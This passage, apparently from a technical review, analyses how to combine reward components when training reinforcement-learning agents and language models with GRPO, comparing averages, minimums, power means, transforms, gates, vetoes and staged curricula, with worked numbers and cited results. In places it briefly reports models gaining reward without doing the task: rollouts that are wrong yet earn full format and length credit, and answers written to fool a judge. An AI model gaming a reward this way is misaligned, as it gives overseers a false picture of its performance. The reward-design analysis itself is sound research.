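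Averages alone can still mislead, because a component with a high average can have almost no effect on what the agent learns if the agent receives it whatever it does. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues trained a separate value estimate for each reward component in simulated robots and vehicles. They then measured each component's *influence*, roughly how far the agent's next action would shift if the designer removed that component. In a simulated lunar lander, the reward for landing hardly affected decisions early in training, while the penalty for crashing had a strong effect that later declined. Low early influence may only mean that the agent hasn't reached a component yet, so the trend in influence matters more than its level at any one time.

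GRPO doesn't train value estimates, but its rollouts contain most of what a designer needs to detect lock-in. For each component, the designer can log the average score, the spread within groups and the share of groups with at least one success. If that share falls for the hard component while the total reward rises, lock-in may have begun. It also helps to count how often each combination of sub-scores occurs. AMRP tracked the share of rollouts that were wrong but earned full marks for format and length, and this share rose sharply under equal weights.

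Terzolo and colleagues track how often a rollout does better than its group on one subtask but worse on another. If such cases disappear while the reward keeps rising, they take that as a warning that the agent has settled on a strategy that relies on one skill.

The agent's behaviour may change before any reward does. In Verma's failed runs with separate normalisation, the number of turns per attempt jumped, and the reward collapsed about 15 training steps later. He recommends saving a copy of the model and intervening when the number of turns passes 1.5 times its normal level, but he calibrated that threshold on his own search agent and doesn't expect it to hold everywhere.

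## What do strict rules cost, and what lies between them and a sum?

Most of the methods in the previous section still add the sub-scores, so a high sub-score can offset a low one. A strict rule prevents this, but it leaves the agent with fewer useful groups to learn from and makes the reward more sensitive to grading errors. Both problems grow with the number of parts.

### How often a strict rule leads to an update

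If a task has five parts and the agent succeeds at each independently with probability 0.7, it completes the whole task with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a group of eight rollouts produces an update only if it contains both successes and failures. The probability that all eight fail is 0.832⁸ = 0.23, and the probability that all eight succeed is negligible, so 77% of groups produce an update. With eight parts and a 50% success rate on each, the agent completes the task once in 256 attempts on average, and only 3% of groups produce an update.

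| Success rate on each part | Useful groups, five parts | Useful groups, eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 60% | 48% | 13% |
| 70% | 77% | 38% |
| 80% | 96% | 77% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

Averaging almost entirely avoids this problem. With eight parts, each passed 50% of the time, all eight rollouts would pass the same number of parts in only about one group in 24,000.

Larger groups help but take more compute. Increasing the group size from eight rollouts to 64 raises the 3% to 22%. Parts that tend to succeed together also help, because full success is then more common than multiplying their success rates suggests. The problem still arises in practice. In ProRubric's single-group variant, all rollouts received the same reward in about two thirds of groups.

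### How grading errors add up

Suppose an answer has five parts that all deserve 0.7, and the judge's score for each is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected average of the five scores is still 0.7, but the expected minimum is about 0.58, because the minimum is the score of whichever part the judge underrated most. The expected minimum falls to about 0.55 with ten parts and about 0.50 with thirty.

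The loss is greatest for answers whose parts are about equally good, so GRPO doesn't cancel it by subtracting the group's mean, as it would if every rollout lost the same amount. Consider a second answer with one part at 0.6 and four at 1.0. Its measured minimum averages 0.60, because the judge's errors on the four good parts rarely change the minimum. The first answer gets a lower reward on average, even though its worst part is better (0.7 against 0.6). Averaging four independent judgments of each part before taking the minimum would halve the errors and raise the first answer's average reward to 0.64, which would restore the correct order.

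Pass-or-fail verdicts have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues trained a model to judge answers to questions about images. It judged 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, which had about three criteria each. Independent errors would have given 85%, so the errors cluster slightly. If errors were independent, a judge with the same accuracy per criterion would get a whole thirty-item checklist right only 21% of the time.

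Strict rules do offer some protection against undeserved credit. On answers written to fool it, the same judge gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time. If an answer fails two criteria and the judge's errors are independent, the judge misses both failures only 3% of the time. But an answer that misleads the judge about one criterion may well mislead it about the other, so the protection is probably weaker than that.

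A faulty criterion can do more damage than a noisy judge. If no answer can satisfy the criterion, every all-or-nothing reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing from that question. If the sub-scores are averaged, every answer loses the same amount, so the loss cancels when answers are compared within their group. If the criterion requires a mistake, such as a wrong date, only answers containing that mistake can get an all-or-nothing reward.

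Yu and colleagues take two precautions against faulty criteria. Several models each draft a checklist, and another step keeps the items that most drafts agree on. When a trustworthy reference answer exists, the drafting model also checks that the answer meets every essential criterion, and treats any failure as an error in the checklist. This check doesn't catch a criterion that the reference answer meets but other correct answers don't.

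### Power means

A designer can choose a rule between the average and the minimum with the *power mean*:

M_p = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s_nᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The next table applies it to two attempts at the coding task, one with a perfect fix and test but almost no documentation, and one with middling scores on every part. For the first attempt, the last column shows how many times more a small improvement in the documentation raises the combined score than the same improvement in the fix.

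| p | (1, 1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Relative value of improving documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.60 | 3.2 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.46 | 0.60 | 10 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 100 |
| −5 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1,000,000 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.60 | only documentation counts |

The preferred attempt changes at about p = 0.5, so for this pair a designer needs to depart only mildly from the average to stop favoring the attempt that neglects documentation.

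At p = 0 or below, a single sub-score of zero makes the whole reward zero, so an agent that has never written any documentation gets no signal. When p is between 0 and 1, that agent still earns some reward for the other parts. With p = 0.5, (1, 1, 0) earns 0.44, (1, 0, 0) earns 0.11 and (0, 0, 0) earns 0. For pass-or-fail parts, this setting squares the share of parts passed, much as *RefineRL* does with tests. With eight parts, the first success adds 1/64 of the full reward and the last adds 15/64, so the agent has a strong incentive to finish but is still rewarded for early progress. However, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) earn the same reward, so the rule doesn't direct the agent to any particular missing part.

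Power means don't work for negative scores, such as the safety margins that control engineers use. A smooth minimum does:

−(1/k) × ln((e^(−k·s₁) + … + e^(−k·s_n)) / n)

A larger k brings the smooth version closer to the true minimum. When the earlier robot learns to reach the nearer target, its margins go from (−9, −1) to (−9, 0), and the true minimum stays at −9. With k = 0.2, the smooth version rises from −6.45 to −6.30. With k = 1, it rises by only 0.0002, which is too little to be much use. So a k small enough to make progress visible also lets a gain on one target partly make up for a shortfall on the other.

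### Transforming scores before adding them

Another approach keeps the sum but first transforms each sub-score so that low scores reduce the total more than high scores raise it. The simplest transformation is the logarithm. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the designer has to add a small constant to each score before taking it. Completely failing one part lowers the reward by about 4.6 points if the constant is 0.01, and by 9.2 if it is 0.0001.

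The *log-sigmoid* avoids an infinite penalty:

f(s) = ln σ(k(s − t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid σ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, which a designer can read as the probability that the part is good enough. If the parts are independent, adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability that all of them are good enough, so the sum acts as a soft "and". Raising a score that is already well above the threshold t adds almost nothing to the sum, while each point lost well below t lowers it by about k. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) studied sigmoid transformations for combining rewards.

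The transformation described earlier from *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* has this formula in the paper's main experiment:

f(s) = ln(s − t + 1) if s > t, and f(s) = 2(s − t) otherwise

The next table compares these transformations on the same two attempts. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Reward | (1, 1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
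|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | −2.30 | −1.53 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids, t = 0.5, k = 10 | −4.03 | −0.94 |
| Utility transformation, t = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Utility transformation, t = 0 | 1.48 | 1.41 |

The last two rows differ only in the threshold, but a different attempt scores higher in each. With t = 0, both attempts are above the threshold on every part, so the extra penalty never applies. The paper also set its threshold at zero, but its reward models can give negative scores, so the penalty can still apply.

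The formula doesn't meet the Inada condition discussed earlier, because the gain per point below the threshold is fixed at 2 rather than unlimited. With t = 0.5, improving a very poor part is worth three times as much as improving a nearly perfect one. An agent could still skip the poor part if improving it takes more than three times as much effort as improving the nearly perfect one.

These transformations make no important difference when every sub-score is 0 or 1. Whatever the function f, each failed part adds f(0) and each passed part adds f(1), so the total depends only on how many parts passed. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same as from a plain count. To make a reward strict when scores are pass-or-fail, the designer has to transform the total, as the squared share does, or multiply the sub-scores.

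The paper also tested the two parts of its transformation separately, replacing either the doubled penalty or the logarithm with a linear score. The table gives each version's share of wins against the plain sum, measured as before.

| Transformation of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 75% | 52% |
| Without the doubled penalty | 88% | 7% |
| Without the logarithm | 65% | 60% |

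Without the doubled penalty, the model often avoided answering questions. This is odd, because a milder penalty for harm should leave more room for helpful answers. It suggests that the results are sensitive to details of training. Averaged across the two columns, the version without the logarithm won nearly as often as the full one (62.5% against 63.5%). Counting low scores double therefore seems to have produced most of the improvement, and the logarithm mainly shifted the balance towards harmlessness.

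### Multiplying without reaching zero

A designer who wants a product that still gives a signal when one part fails can put a floor under each factor:

R = (1 − λ(1 − s₁)) × … × (1 − λ(1 − s_n))

If λ is 1, this is the ordinary product. If λ is below 1, no factor can fall below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, the neglectful attempt scores 0.28 and the even one 0.31. With λ = 0.4, they score 0.64 and 0.59, so the neglectful attempt again scores higher. The floor preserves the signal by letting strong parts make up for weak ones to some extent, and a high floor allows as much compensation as an average does.

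The penalty factors in *SCOPE-RL*, mentioned earlier, have floors of this kind. They apply in its second stage of training, which judges how a model reached a correct answer. A wrong answer earns nothing. For a correct one, a judge labels every step as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal or an error, and the reward is

(share of useful steps) × (penalty factors) × 1 / (1 + 0.5·ln(N + 1))

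where N is the number of steps. The penalty weights λ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversals and 0.40 for errors. Take a ten-step solution with six useful steps, two mechanical, one redundant and one wrong. The useful share is 0.6, the penalties multiply to 0.93 and the length factor is 0.45, for a reward of 0.25. The penalties take off only 7%, while the missing useful steps take off 40%.

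Removing the penalties nevertheless lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 66.35% to 60.86%. Removing the useful share lowered it to 58.81%, and removing the length factor lowered it to 63.33%. Small penalties may matter because GRPO magnifies small differences when every answer in a group is correct. But all these versions started from a model that already scored 65.86%, so each reduced version finished worse than it began, and some of the differences may come from instability in the second stage. The comparison also never tests adding the factors instead of multiplying them, so it gives no direct evidence for multiplication.

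The standard reward for the simulated walker in an earlier section also uses a bounded factor, multiplying a posture score by (5 × speed + 1)/6. A robot that stands perfectly and doesn't move earns 1/6, so it can learn to stand before it learns to run. A robot with a posture score of zero earns nothing at any speed. The posture score is itself a weighted sum, so being upright can still make up for low height.

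The effect of multiplying scores also depends on how the designer converts errors into scores. Suppose a robot imitates a recorded movement, and each of three tracking errors e earns a score of exp(−e). Multiplying the scores gives exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + e₃)), which depends only on the total error. Errors of (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1) then earn the same product, about 0.05, whereas averaging the scores gives 0.68 and 0.37. Multiplying therefore doesn't reward the uneven performance more, as averaging does, but it still lets a small error on one joint make up for a large one on another. To prevent that, the designer needs to use the minimum score or a penalty that grows faster than the error.

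### Gates and vetoes

A gate is strict about selected parts and lenient about the rest. This limits the loss of signal to the parts that really are essential. It also sets priorities during training without any weights, as a calculation in *SCOPE-RL* shows. If a share c of the rollouts in a group is correct, and the correct ones have an average quality score of μ with variance ν, the variance of the gated reward is

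cν + c(1 − c)μ²

Suppose half the rollouts are correct, and quality scores average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second term then supplies 93% of the variance, so the update mostly teaches the model to be correct. Once every rollout is correct, the second term is zero and the update depends only on quality.

The effect of Yu and colleagues' gate on an answer depends partly on the other answers in its group. Before applying the gate, their method stretches each criterion's scores within the group, because answers with one mistake and answers with ten can both score above 0.9. If some answers score above a threshold and others below it, the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If all score above it, the stretched scores run from 0.5 to 1.

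If three rollouts score 0.3, 0.6 and 1 on an essential criterion, stretching changes their scores to 0, 0.43 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the middle rollout passes before stretching but fails afterwards, so it loses its whole reward. In a group where everyone scored 0.6, it would have received full credit. Stretching creates differences to learn from, but it also makes passing the gate depend on the other rollouts in the group.

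Their rubric method outperformed training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 visual benchmarks, with each of three training sets. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the method also had extra criteria, its own trained judge and the stretched scores.

A *veto* works in the opposite direction, cancelling the reward when an answer contains something forbidden. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision model on roughly 50,000 questions about images, each with around seven criteria. Half the reward came from the final answer and half from the weighted share of positive criteria that the answer met. Some criteria described a *pitfall*, a common mistake or hallucination, and a confirmed pitfall cancelled both halves.

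In the coding task, suppose nearly empty documentation is a pitfall and the pass mark for each part is 0.5. The attempt scoring (1, 1, 0.1) then earns 0, and the attempt scoring (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) earns 1. If only the documentation were essential, the gate Yu and colleagues used would give the first attempt 0 and the second 0.6, ignoring the stretching.

Under a veto, one false alarm takes away a sound answer's entire reward. If a checklist has two pitfalls and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, this happens to about 10% of sound answers. Tian and colleagues guard against one source of false alarms by not applying the veto when the judge crashes or returns an unreadable verdict on a pitfall. This doesn't protect against mistakes in the criteria themselves. The judge is given only the answer and the criterion, not the image, so if the checklist misdescribes the image, a correct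 description could trigger the veto.

On the general and academic benchmarks, training on final answers alone scored 66.25, and adding the checklist to the reward raised the score to 67.74. Also computing a separate advantage for each criterion, and applying it to only part of the response, raised it to 68.04. None of these comparisons removes only the veto. The run trained on final answers used a batch size of 480, against 192 for the main checklist run, which could explain some of the gap.

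### Credit up to the first mistake

The clearest test of a stricter rule comes from the first stage of *SCOPE-RL*. For hard mathematics problems, a teacher model prepares a chain of sub-questions, each of which builds on earlier answers. The model in training sees the sub-questions but not their answers, and has to solve them all before the main problem. Its reward is

0.5 × (share of sub-questions answered correctly before the first mistake) + 0.5 × (1 if every answer, including the final one, is correct)

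Suppose a task has four sub-questions and a final answer, and the model gets only the second sub-question wrong. If each answer counted separately with the same weights, the model would earn 0.875. Under this rule it earns 0.125, because the later answers can't have followed properly from the earlier ones. The model may have guessed them or found another route.

The rule is strict about order but still gives a frequent learning signal. If each of eight steps has a 50% chance of success, all eight rollouts in a group make their first mistake at the same step, and so produce no update, less than 1% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward would leave 97% of such groups without an update.

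The researchers compared rewards on the same prompts with Qwen3-8B. The table gives average accuracy on four science and mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, final answer only | 55.80% |
| With sub-questions, final answer only | 57.63% |
| With sub-questions, each answer rewarded separately | 60.19% |
| With sub-questions, credit up to the first mistake | 65.86% |

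The last two rows differ in how the reward combines the answers, so the 5.7-point gap between them is unusually direct evidence that the rule matters. However, the gap seems to come from one run per rule, and the benchmarks contain only 392 different problems. The result also depends on the questions forming a chain. Two annotators checked 200 of the chains and found that every later question depended on an earlier one. A bug fix, a test and a page of documentation have no such order, so stopping credit at the first failure would make the reward depend on the order in which the designer listed them.

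### Starting lenient and becoming strict

Strict rules lose less signal as the agent improves, so a designer can start with a lenient rule and tighten it later. *SCOPE-RL* does this separately for each problem, based on how often the model solves it. The model first makes eight attempts at the original problem. If at least half are correct, it gets the stricter reward and learns from the final answers alone. Otherwise it makes eight new attempts with the sub-questions and gets partial credit.

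The results depended heavily on when sub-questions were given. The adaptive version reached 65.86%, compared with 58.54% when every problem had sub-questions and 58.88% when fixed difficulty labels determined in advance which problems had them. On a second training set, giving partial credit whenever fewer than half the attempts were correct reached 62.36%. Raising that cut-off to three quarters gave partial credit more often and lowered the score to 54.24%, barely above the 53.58% from final answers alone. The researchers report the cut-off that scored best on these same benchmarks, so the adaptive version's lead may be somewhat inflated.

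The whole procedure then becomes stricter in the second stage, which drops the sub-questions and rewards only correct final answers. This stage raised accuracy slightly, from 65.86% to 66.35%, and shortened solutions by 16%. Mixing the rewards of both stages from the start reached only 60.98% accuracy. These results support training in stages, but they don't isolate the effect of stricter rewards, because the second stage also grades the quality of the reasoning, uses a lower learning rate and allows longer answers.

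A lenient start adds little signal if the agent already succeeds often, which may be why the two-stage reward for code brought no gain. To decide when to tighten the rule, a designer can use the logged sub-scores from recent rollouts to calculate what a stricter rule would have awarded, and so what share of groups would still have contained different rewards. Switching would stop most learning if that share were 3%, as with eight parts at 50%, but at 77% the agent would still learn from most groups. With the power mean, the designer can also tighten the rule gradually, lowering p a little at a time and repeating the check before each change.
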